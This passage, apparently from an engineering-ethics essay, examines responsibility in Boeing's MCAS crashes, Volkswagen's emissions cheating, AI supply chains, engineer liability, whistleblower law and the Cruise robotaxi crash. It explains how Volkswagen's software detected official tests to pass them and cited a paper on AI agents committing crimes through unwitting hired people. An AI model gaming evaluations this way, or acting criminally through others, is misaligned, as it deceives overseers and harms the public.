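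Investigators differ on how thoroughly Boeing retested MCAS after giving it more power. The NTSB says pilots evaluated the new version in a simulator and the rating did not change. AirlineRatings reports that Indonesia's investigators found Boeing had not simulated the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations.

### How every team can meet its target

An invented example shows how much one wrong assumption can matter. The software in an airplane misfires once per 100,000 flight hours, which is exactly what its developers promised. A second team has to show that crews can handle a misfire 99% of the time. It tests them in a simulator, and they do. A safety team multiplies the two results:

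crashes per hour = misfires per hour × share of misfires that crews fail to handle

= 1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

Suppose a system misfires once in 100,000 flight hours, and crews in a simulator handle 99% of the misfires. That implies one crash in 10 million flight hours. But in real airplanes each misfire comes with a burst of false alarms, and crews fail to handle half of the misfires, which raises the rate to 50 crashes in 10 million hours. Each team has still met its own target, because nobody had the job of checking whether the simulator's 99% held in real airplanes.

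The developers could halve the number of misfires, but that would still leave 25 crashes. A second sensor would help much more. Suppose each sensor fails once per 100,000 hours, and the software misfires only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, this happens once in 10 billion hours, and crews who fail half the time would crash once in 20 billion hours. The true figure would be worse, because ice or a software bug can affect both sensors, but the airplane's safety would still depend much less on a guess about pilots.

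### Whether MCAS met its specification

After the first crash, the FAA reviewed MCAS and, in a draft it never finalized, found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no "noncompliances". Indonesia's investigators concluded that the single sensor had met all the certification requirements, but only under incorrect assumptions about pilots. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told House investigators that because the aircraft had been certified, "it has been determined as safe". This is close to the compliance view. The House committee concluded instead that the rules must be badly flawed if a compliant airplane can crash twice in five months.

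MCAS did not meet all of Boeing's own requirements, though. Boeing required that it not interfere with recovery from a dive or have "any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane". It plainly failed both requirements in the two crashes. It is also debatable whether Boeing's analysis met the FAA's rules. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, reproduces one rule that requires the analysis to consider the warnings a crew receives and what the crew has to do about them. Boeing left some of those warnings out.

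The Robin Rigg foundations failed in a similar way. MT Højgaard relied on an official value for δ that was wrong, and Boeing relied on official guidance about pilots that nobody seems to have checked. But Boeing had some evidence against the four-second reaction time it assumed for pilots, while nobody at MT Højgaard had evidence that the value of δ was wrong.

### Who knew what

That evidence dated from 2012, when two Boeing test pilots faced a runaway stabilizer in a simulator during a steep turn. One dealt with it in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. The other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked colleagues whether they should raise the hazard rating, because some pilots might not recognize the problem fast enough. They did not raise it, and from 2015 to 2018 Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six versions of an internal document,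 apparently without telling the FAA.

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer who also did certification work on the FAA's behalf, as an authorized representative, asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activations, the same engineer recommended looking into them. Someone else asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly answered that "MCAS shuts down immediately". Participants in a meeting a week later decided that no redesign was needed, because other systems would react to a bad sensor and the effect of MCAS would be small in comparison. Boeing later told the committee that its experts had expected crews to manage with well-understood techniques.

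Other employees were trying to keep pilot training short, because airlines would save money if pilots who already flew the 737 did not need simulator sessions for the MAX. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as new might have a "greater certification and training impact". The group agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. On March 30, 2016, a few hours after managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the change. House investigators could not determine whether Forkner did, and a jury later acquitted him of fraud.

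| What someone knew | Who knew it | Who apparently did not |
|---|---|---|
| A test pilot needed over ten seconds, with "catastrophic" results | The engineers who wrote the internal document, and at least four authorized representatives | The FAA, the airlines and the MAX's two most senior managers |
| MCAS relied on one sensor | Engineers working on MCAS | The chief project engineer |
| MCAS could activate repeatedly | A test pilot and several engineers | The chief project engineer |
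| MCAS had become more powerful | The managers who approved it and the engineers who proposed it | The FAA official who dealt with the manual |
| MCAS existed | Boeing, the FAA and some airline staff | Most MAX pilots |

These facts were most dangerous together. Boeing's engineers had rated the failure in the steep turn as hazardous rather than catastrophic, on the condition that pilots were trained and worked as a team. Meanwhile, their colleagues were trying to tell pilots as little as possible about MCAS.

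The FAA was in no better position to put the facts together. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. Its staff wrote 88 papers on particular issues with the airplane, none specifically about MCAS. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that the international panel found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known nothing about the decision. He also rejected blaming the whole organization, because that treats the official who objected like the one who gave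 the order. He thought people should ask what each official contributed, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she used the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis of fault, under which a person is at fault for a harm if they caused it by doing something that made it unduly likely. With software, the designer may be careless while the user's action directly causes the harm, so neither seems to fit the whole definition.

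In *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem more strictly, as a situation in which a group is morally responsible for something but none of its members is. A company with one guilty employee who is hard to identify does not have this problem and only needs a better investigation.

They give five conditions for blaming an individual. Three match Noorman's conditions of causal contribution, knowledge and freedom. The other two are that the person is capable of acting responsibly and has done something wrong. The teams in the invented example probably don't meet the wrongdoing condition, since each did its job, and may not meet the knowledge condition either. If their company should have checked the 99% in realistic conditions but gave nobody the task, this is a true problem of many hands, because the company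 is responsible and the teams are not.

### Three people at Boeing

It is less clear that Boeing had the problem in this strict sense. Everyone involved met the capacity condition, and causal contribution does not narrow things down much either. The Indonesian investigator Nurcahyo Utomo named nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, and Malaysiakini quotes him as saying that it might not have happened if any one of them had been absent. Some of them involved the airline's maintenance and the pilots rather than Boeing. The other three conditions distinguish better among the people at Boeing.

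The engineer who asked about the single sensor suspected the danger, raised it in writing and raised a related problem six months later. That is more than most colleagues did and roughly what NSPE's ethics board asked of Engineer A. But the engineer was also an authorized representative, who is supposed to look after the FAA's interests, and apparently never told the FAA. No rule specifically required it, and colleagues had decided there was nothing to fix. The engineer was presumably free to report the danger anyway, though it is hard to know how Boeing would have reacted. The engineer seems to deserve some blame, but not much.

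The engineers who kept recording the ten-second result had better evidence. The result came from one of only two pilots, during an extreme turn that airline pilots rarely make. If only 1% of pilots responded too slowly, the chance of seeing at least one in a sample of two would be 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. To be 95% confident that no more than 1% of pilots are too slow, Boeing would have needed to test about 300 without a failure. The result did not prove the assumption false, but it gave the engineers a good reason to test more pilots. Instead, they copied it into six versions of a document and never settled the question, perhaps because each thought one of the readers would deal with it.

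Teal approved the redesign. He told House investigators that at the time he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a ten-second delay could be catastrophic. He also said that no engineers formally reported to him: "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". A chief engineer cannot know every detail of an airliner and has to trust specialists. But Teal described himself as responsible for the airplane's requirements, design, testing and certification, and he had the authority to demand answers from any of the engineers. Because his job included finding out, not knowing is a weaker excuse for him. He could have learned what happened when the sensor was wrong by asking one question, a fairly obvious one about software that can push an airplane's nose down. On these facts he seems open to criticism for not asking, though that is less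 serious than knowingly approving a danger.

So there may be no gap at Boeing between the company's responsibility and that of individuals. Nor is there the other kind of responsibility gap, which arises when nobody could have foreseen what the system did. It is still troubling that each person's fault looks small next to 346 deaths.

### Whether sharing responsibility shrinks it

If 20 people could each have prevented the crashes, Ladd would have rejected the idea that each is responsible for only a twentieth of the deaths, or about 17. An engineer who sees that a sensor is unsafe and says nothing has done the same thing whether she was the only one who saw it or one of 20. It would be odd if she became less guilty because a colleague also kept quiet.

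Unlike blame, compensation can be divided. If a court awards $20 million, 20 equally responsible parties can pay $1 million each, and the victims should not collect the full amount from each. Nissenbaum wanted to keep accountability separate from liability to compensate partly for reasons like this. People who think blame can be divided may be confusing the two.

Engineers on a large project do have to rely on each other, and someone who reasonably believes that a colleague has checked the sensor has less reason to check it. Their share of the responsibility is smaller because of that belief, not because many people were involved. The engineer who was told that MCAS would shut down had some excuse of this kind, more than the colleague who gave the wrong answer.

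Checkers who rely too much on each other can also defeat the purpose of having several. If one careful inspector misses 10% of faults, two working independently miss only 1%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and so misses 40%, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, which is worse than one careful inspector alone. People who expect their responsibility to shrink when they share it may well relax in this way.

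### Three possible remedies

A company could make one person responsible for each important assumption. At Boeing, the person responsible for the assumption that pilots respond to MCAS within four seconds would have collected the ten-second result, asked for more tests, and reexamined the assumption when MCAS became four times as powerful. In the invented example, the person responsible for the 99% figure would have had to ask whether the simulator included the false alarms.

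This is probably the most useful of the remedies, but only if the owner has a narrow job and some authority. Teal was responsible for nearly everything, and he missed the facts that mattered. An owner who cannot pay for tests or delay a release may be little more than someone to blame afterwards. Owners also need a good way to test what they own. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules, which would help every manufacturer, including those without a conscientious engineer.

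Engineers could also have a duty to ask questions across team boundaries. Such a duty would have helped in the X-ray case, where the programmer never asked about the patient. It would have helped less at Boeing, where engineers asked several of the right questions and got poor answers. Perhaps whoever answers a safety question should also have to show the evidence. A simulator run with a false sensor reading would have shown that MCAS did not shut down. A project with 100 engineers has 4,950 pairs of people who could question each other, so it makes sense to limit the duty to assumptions that an engineer's own work relies on.

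Collective liability makes the whole company pay, whoever was at fault. Victims don't have to work out which email mattered, and managers have a financial reason to get teams to talk to each other. Nissenbaum favored strict liability for software producers, which does not require proof of carelessness. But a company can pay without learning much. Ladd worried that talk of collective responsibility could get in the way of improvement if nobody investigated what had gone wrong. The payment also usually comes from shareholders or insurers, so it may not matter much to an engineer deciding whether to send an awkward email. Liability seems to work best alongside named owners, because it gives the company a reason to appoint them and listen to them.

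### AI supply chains

Boeing at least employed most of the people who knew about MCAS and could have brought them together. It had more trouble with its suppliers. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on more than 80% of the airplanes because the software made it depend on an optional display. Boeing publicly blamed the supplier, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had missed the problem when it tested the software in 2015.

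AI systems often pass through more companies than this. One company may collect the data, another train a general-purpose model, a third adapt it for hospitals and a fourth install it. Suppose a hospital's triage model assigns the wrong urgency to 2% of patients, as its developer accurately reports. The company that installs it assumes that nurses will catch 95% of these mistakes, which would leave one patient in 1,000 (0.02 × 0.05) with the wrong urgency. If busy nurses catch only half, the figure rises to ten in 1,000. The developer's error rate is still accurate, and the nurses work for the hospital, not for the developer or the installer.

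In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Nissenbaum, A. Feder Cooper and other colleagues argue that machine learning has made all four of her barriers worse. Developers assemble systems from datasets, models and toolkits that strangers made, so there are more hands. People can also dismiss a model's mistakes as unavoidable statistical error, much as they used to dismiss bugs. Every triage model will make some errors, but that does not explain why a model misses four in five patients of one kind.

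David Widder, who led the survey of developers' ethical concerns, and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Under responsible AI guidelines, engineers are supposed to consider how their systems might cause harm, but the interviewees often thought this was beyond their power or outside their job, and was the responsibility of whoever came before or after them in the chain. Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts so that nobody has to understand the whole. The interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is, but it resembles what happened at Boeing. AI engineers face the added difficulty that the next person in the chain may work for a company they have never heard of.

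Very few companies could build a modern AI system alone, though, so modularity is not simply an excuse. Someone who publishes a general image-recognition tool also cannot foresee everything people will do with it. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), describe an "accountability horizon", beyond which a company cannot see who else is involved. Under the knowledge condition, engineers are less to blame for what lies past that horizon, unless they or their employers chose not to look.

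More recent work suggests that passing information along the chain helps but is not enough. Aspen Hopkins, Sarah Cen and colleagues found in *AI Supply Chains* (2025) that explanations of a model's decisions can become misleading as they pass from one company to the next. They also found that a base model developer's choices affect the products that others build by training the model further. A hospital software company might therefore inherit a weakness that it cannot easily remove.

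All the remedies are harder to apply between companies. A contract can name the owner of an assumption, but a small customer may be unable to make a large AI developer sign it. A developer with a million customers cannot answer each one's questions, so it has to publish what they need. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose models to tell anyone who builds on them what the models can and cannot do, though many open models are exempt. Collective liability can also extend across companies in the supply chain. Under Europe's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person can generally claim the full amount from any one of the companies liable for the same damage, and the companies can then argue among themselves about who should bear it.

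Widder and Nafus recommend that individual engineers start with the people they deal with directly, since nobody can oversee the whole chain. Someone who prepares data for the triage model cannot watch nurses use it, but if they notice that only 50 of 1,000 ill patients have unusual symptoms, they can tell the developer who receives the data and ask whether anyone plans to check how the model performs on those 50.

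## Volkswagen's emissions software and the personal liability of employed engineers

Many people at Volkswagen knew exactly what its emissions software did because they had designed it to cheat, whereas few people at Boeing knew enough to see how dangerous MCAS was. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 585,000 diesel vehicles in the United States that met pollution limits in official tests but exceeded them on the road. Courts have since sentenced several employees to prison, including James Liang, an engineer whose lawyer said he had followed orders.

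### How the software recognized a test

US regulators test a car's emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the car run at speed while staying in place. The test follows a published pattern of speeds. When Volkswagen's software detected that pattern, it ran the car in a mode that kept nitrogen oxides, which can cause breathing problems, within the legal limit. Otherwise the software cut back the emissions controls, and the car sometimes released 35 times the limit. Volkswagen admitted this in a statement of facts it agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice when it pleaded guilty in 2017.

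The cheating began in 2006, when Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market. Supervisors realized they could not meet the stricter emissions limits due in 2007 and still build a car that enough people would buy, so they had engineers adapt software from Audi, a subsidiary. Audi also cheated with its own larger engines. Its cars injected less of the fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, which allowed a smaller fluid tank and a bigger trunk.

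In May 2006 one engineer warned colleagues by email that the Audi function was pure test-cheating and could "absolutely not be used" in the American project. That fall, lower-level engineers took their objections to a supervisor in charge of engine development, who told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

By 2012, parts were failing in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cheating software was leaving the cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two senior supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had presented. The engineers then made the cars start in road mode and added a check on the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a dynamometer test. Some of them had qualms about this change as well and asked a senior supervisor to decide, and he approved it in April 2013. Volkswagen later installed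 the new version in existing cars during maintenance and told the owners it was an improvement.

Apart from its purpose, this was competent work. The engineers looked for the cause of a failure, designed a fix and got it approved. Those who objected did roughly what NSPE's ethics board asked of Engineer A, since they explained the problem and left the decision to management. But Engineer A's company was entitled to decide whether to pay for more tests, whereas Volkswagen's managers chose to break the law and the engineers helped them do it.

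In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found that two Volkswagen models polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. For more than a year, employees gave regulators false explanations. Supervisors approved a script for a meeting with California officials on August 19, 2015, but one employee ignored it and told the officials that the cars treated their emissions differently during tests. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating about two weeks later.

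### The sentences

Liang worked in Volkswagen's diesel department in Germany from 1983 to 2008. His task was to calibrate the software to recognize the American tests, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*. He then became Leader of Diesel Competence at a company test center in California and attended some of the meetings where colleagues lied to regulators. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiracy and agreed to help investigators. In August 2017 Judge Sean Cox sentenced him to 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine. Prosecutors had asked for 36 months and $20,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volkswagen engineer gets prison term and $200,000 fine in emissions-cheating case* (2017).

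Oliver Schmidt, who had managed the company's environmental office in the United States, was sentenced that December to 84 months in prison and fined $400,000. He had not designed the software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*, he learned of it only in the summer of 2015, then met regulators twice and hid it from them on management's instructions. He also admitted obstructing justice. Schmidt asked for a shorter sentence because his bosses had coached him to lie, though he also told the judge, "I only have myself to blame" (Wagman, 2017, *VW Exec Sentenced in Emissions Scandal*). His prison sentence, for a few weeks of lying to regulators, was more than twice as long as the one Liang received for years of work on the device, though Schmidt's rank, his extra offenses and Liang's cooperation probably explain much of the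 difference.

US prosecutors also charged several managers who were in Germany and out of their reach. On May 26, 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted two of them, Jens Hadler and Heinz-Jakob Neusser, of fraud, along with two other men. Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, was sentenced to four and a half years in prison, and the engineer Hanno Jelden to two years and seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). Neusser received a suspended sentence of one year and three months (The Guardian's *Four former Volkswagen managers convicted of fraud in 'dieselgate' trial* (2025)), and a former department head received one of one year and ten months.

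The four men had presented themselves as scapegoats. *Urteil gegen Ex-VW-Manager* (2025) reported that the defense announced an appeal on the day of the verdict and that Jelden's lawyer called the verdict wrong. Under German law, such an appeal keeps a conviction from becoming final until a higher court rules. A fifth criminal trial, with six defendants, has opened in Braunschweig (Rhein-Zeitung, *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*, 2026), more than eleven years after the scandal broke.

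### Why orders did not excuse them

Liang's lawyer said that he was not "greedy or immoral" and had obeyed to keep his job and support his family. That may well be true, but it is not a legal defense. American law excuses a person who commits a crime under duress, which generally means a threat of death or serious injury. The threat of losing a job does not count, although a judge can consider it at sentencing. Cox found that Liang had known about the cheating and worked to cover it up.

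The law has good reason not to excuse engineers for following orders. If it did, a company could commit almost any technical crime by having managers make the decisions and engineers write the code. Engineers who wanted to refuse would also lose a useful argument, which is that they might go to prison for complying.

Being an outside firm did not excuse IAV either. The German engineering company, which helped Volkswagen, pleaded guilty and paid $35 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *IAV GmbH Sentenced to Pay $35 Million Criminal Fine*. Trail King escaped liability for the trailer gate because it had relied on its customer's plans in good faith, but a contractor that knows the plans are for a fraud cannot use that defense.

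The Volkswagen cases were easier to judge than most cases about AI will be. The defendants in the United States admitted that they knew what the software did and that they deceived regulators about it, and the specification itself was illegal. Hardly anyone who holds the compliance view would defend them, since that view covers only competent work on a lawful request. The prosecutions therefore do little to settle whether an engineer owes more than the specification requires.

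If the developers of the hospital's triage model had secretly trained it on the same 1,000 patients the hospital was going to use for the test, and then told the hospital to expect 95% in practice, they would have done something close to what Volkswagen did. The ordinary case is far from this. Developers who never thought to check the patients with unusual symptoms might be careless, but they have not deceived anyone.

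### What prosecutors could not prove about Mark Forkner

Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, had persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In November 2016, after a simulator session, he wrote to a colleague that MCAS was active at low speeds and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Two months later he reminded the FAA to delete MCAS from the manual, and he did not mention that the system was active at low speeds.

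Prosecutors charged him in 2021, and four counts of wire fraud went to trial. They argued that he had kept MCAS out of the manuals by misleading the FAA, and that airlines had then paid Boeing for airplanes without having information they needed. The prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had knowingly joined a scheme to cheat the airlines out of money, using false or misleading statements that mattered to them, and that he had used interstate communications to carry it out. Showing that he had been careless or that the FAA had been misinformed was not enough.

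The defense replied that Boeing's engineers had never told him how MCAS had changed, that his message was about a malfunctioning simulator, and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022, a Texas jury acquitted him after less than two hours of deliberation.

The word "unknowingly" helps explain why Forkner's case was much harder than Liang's. Liang had calibrated the device himself, while Forkner's message could be read as an admission or as a complaint that nobody had told him anything. One can agree with the jury and still think Forkner should have asked the engineers about MCAS before writing to the FAA again. Fraud law does not punish a failure to ask, so it would not apply to the X-ray programmer or to the Boeing engineers who never followed up on the ten-second result.

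### Suing the engineer as well as the firm

Civil courts can hear claims of carelessness, and the person suing needs to show only that the carelessness more likely than not occurred. But the courts disagree about when an employee is personally liable for it.

In *Moransais v. Heathman* (1999), a Florida home buyer had hired an engineering firm to inspect a house and later found serious defects that he said the inspection should have revealed. His contract was with the firm, and his losses were purely financial, which people can usually recover only through a contract. Florida's supreme court still allowed him to sue the firm's engineers for professional negligence. It reasoned that professionals owe a duty of care because of their own training and standing, and that the engineers could foresee that a careless inspection would hurt the buyer. State law also kept engineers personally responsible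 for their own mistakes when they practiced through a corporation.

The Supreme Court of Canada had reached the opposite result in *Edgeworth Construction v. N.D. Lea & Associates* (1993). Edgeworth lost money building a section of highway in British Columbia, which it blamed on errors in the plans. The province had hired the engineering firm N.D. Lea to prepare the plans, so Edgeworth had no contract with the firm. The court held that the firm could still be liable because it knew contractors would rely on its plans when they bid. The individual engineers were not liable. Edgeworth had sued them only because their seals were on the drawings, and Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that a seal shows that a qualified engineer prepared a drawing but does not guarantee that the drawing is accurate.

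The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The Florida buyer complained about how particular engineers had done his inspection, while Edgeworth said little about what any one engineer had done wrong. McLachlin also pointed out that the firm could have protected itself, for example by printing a disclaimer on the plans. An employee usually can't add a disclaimer or raise the price to cover the risk.

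Florida's law has since moved closer to Canada's. Under a 2013 law, a firm's contract can protect its individual engineers from claims for financial losses if it includes a prominent notice of this protection and the firm carries the insurance that the contract requires.

*Moransais* probably would not cover most AI developers. Florida's courts count an occupation as a profession for this purpose only if it requires a license and at least a four-year degree, and software developers need no license. A patient whom the triage model physically harmed would not need *Moransais*, because employees are generally liable for injuries they carelessly cause, even while doing their job. But she would have to show that a particular engineer owed her a duty of care and breached it.

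### Why injured people seldom bother

An employer is normally liable for its employees' carelessness at work, and it has more money than they do. Suppose the patient has lost $2 million, the developer has $10 million of insurance, and the engineer who skipped the check has savings of $150,000. The patient can collect her loss only once, so if she wins against the company, the engineer's savings add nothing. If the company is bankrupt, they cover 7.5% of what she lost. Suing the engineer would also antagonize someone who might have been a helpful witness. Some people suing OpenAI over ChatGPT have listed unnamed employees as defendants, but this is unusual.

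Even an employee who loses a lawsuit may not have to pay. California, where many AI companies are based, requires employers to cover employees' losses from doing their jobs or following instructions, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed at the time that the instructions were unlawful. The rule would cover the triage engineers but not someone like Liang, much the same distinction the criminal courts made.

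Companies can also claim money from their own executives. Volkswagen attributed about €300 million of its losses to Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, and settled with him for €4.1 million, about 1.4% of that amount. *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (ntv, 2026) reports that a court in Celle ruled in October 2026 that the shareholders' approval of the settlement was invalid. If a rich executive pays such a small share, civil damages are unlikely to be much of a burden for an ordinary engineer.

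### Should AI executives be personally liable?

Giorgos Tsetis, who made a fortune from hair-growth supplements and has invested in Anthropic and xAI, thinks AI executives risk too little. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026), he would hold them personally responsible when they release systems they know to be seriously dangerous, underfund their safety teams, ignore warnings or hide problems. He does not want to punish every failure. In his experience, companies use a checklist to decide what to test, while personal liability makes their leaders worry about what is not on the list.

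That states the wider-duty view neatly, but a rule that depends on what executives know would give them a reason not to find out, as the warning condition in *Boyle* does. American food and drug law avoids this. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain, who had been fined $250 over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent the problem and failed to. They did not have to prove intent. A rule like this would make it risky for a chief engineer such as Michael Teal not to ask about a critical sensor. It seems fair if the penalties are small, but much less fair if someone could go to prison for a danger nobody had told them about.

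Other proposals would not limit liability to what people knew. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers AI agents that commit crimes by hiring people online who do not realize they are taking part in a crime. Perhaps nobody involved intended one. Krook would fill this responsibility gap partly by making developers liable for public harms and systemic risks, including through offenses that need no proof of intent. Australia's government has proposed an offense of failing to prevent harm by AI, which could apply to a company or an individual. A lawyer interviewed in *Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026) doubted that criminal law could deal well with behavior that may be unpredictable.

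The main worry about any law that covers individuals is that junior engineers would become scapegoats. Their names are on the code, while the people who set the deadlines may have given their orders verbally. Volkswagen's American chief executive at first blamed "a couple of software engineers", according to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*. Many more people turned out to be involved, some of them senior. The courts did not reserve the harshest punishment for junior engineers. The heaviest American sentence went to a manager, and the heaviest in Braunschweig went to the former head of diesel development.

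Fear of punishment can also make people hide what they know. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents in 2015, partly to protect themselves. If AI engineers were liable for every danger they had noticed, some would stop recording those dangers, and the next team would not learn of them.

It would probably be better to make liability depend on authority. Executives could be liable for dangers they should have discovered, because they can pay for tests and delay a release. An ordinary engineer would be personally liable to the state only for knowingly taking part in something illegal or deceiving people about a danger, and would not be liable after reporting the problem honestly. Engineers who were merely careless would not be liable to the state, but the company would still have to compensate the victims and could fire those engineers.

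### Protection for people who report dangers

An engineer can hardly be expected to report a danger if the employer can fire them for it. Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report something illegal. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, complained in an open letter that such laws were not enough, because nobody had yet regulated many of the risks that worried them.

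California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, partly addresses this. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to managers, even if no law has been broken. The largest developers must also let employees report such risks anonymously inside the company and keep those employees informed of its response.

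But the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who discovered a danger might not qualify. A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A triage model that misses patients one at a time would not count, even if the total eventually passed 50. The company that made it would probably also be too small for the law to apply. Another California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal conduct, but a 20% detection rate may be legal.

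The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help the triage engineer more. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to deal properly with a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no threshold of 50 victims, and companies could not use confidentiality agreements to get around it. Like the RISE Act, it will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

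An employee who won a case under the bill could get their job back, with double back pay. This would have helped the programmer who quit over the flood-insurance software a good deal, if he had stayed until he was fired. It would help an engineer on an H-1B visa less, because they might have to leave the country long before a court ruled.

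## The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

Whistleblower laws help only if somebody has noticed a danger. On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Apparently none of Cruise's engineers had foreseen that the taxi could drag someone while pulling over.

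The main evidence is a technical review by the consulting firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) released with a law firm's report on Cruise's dealings with regulators. Cruise commissioned both and blacked out much of the technical review. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, uses them in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) to draw safety lessons that neither was meant to cover.

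### The crash

The robotaxi, with nobody inside, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. During the 2.6 seconds she took to cross its lane, the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks. Oncoming traffic then blocked her path, and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and later fled.

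| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the car is about 21.5 feet from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders it to brake and steer away |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
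| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi stopped for about a twentieth of a second. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already dragging the pedestrian.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had braked by the time she landed in its lane. No human driver reacts that fast, but the Nissan had hit her about two seconds earlier, in full view of the robotaxi's cameras. Exponent wrote in its summary that a collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first crash, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that the car had several possible ways to avoid hitting her.

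### What worked, what went wrong and what nobody had required

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The software had lost track of the pedestrian, but it detected that something was in the road and braked in case it was a person. The pullover also worked in a narrow sense, because Cruise had designed its cars to move out of traffic after many kinds of collision and reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". The dragging ended when a routine check detected that one rear wheel was turning differently from the others. The software then stopped the car without detecting that a person was the cause. Without that check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

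The main perception error was that the software registered the frontal impact with the pedestrian as a side impact. A frontal impact would have made the car stop immediately and stay there, but a side impact called for a pullover. The pedestrian was so close to the front of the car that its body hid most of her from its lidars, the laser sensors that measure distance. They could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them. The car was also already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the map mislabeled the lane's edge.

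Cruise had guarded against one such problem by programming the software to treat anything other than a vehicle as a person after a collision. It therefore did not matter that the software had stopped recognizing her as a pedestrian.

Other gaps look like omissions from the requirements, although the redactions make this hard to confirm. The software checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would get in the robotaxi's way, but not whether they would hit each other. Apparently nothing required the car to locate the pedestrian, or to wait for a remote assistant, before it moved again. Exponent says an alert human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

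Cruise's engineers did not need to predict that a Nissan would throw a person into the next lane. Hardly anyone would write a requirement for that, so Cruise's staff had a point when they used terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" in discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian. But people can end up under a car in many ways, for example by falling off a bicycle, and a rule against moving until someone has checked underneath would cover all of them.

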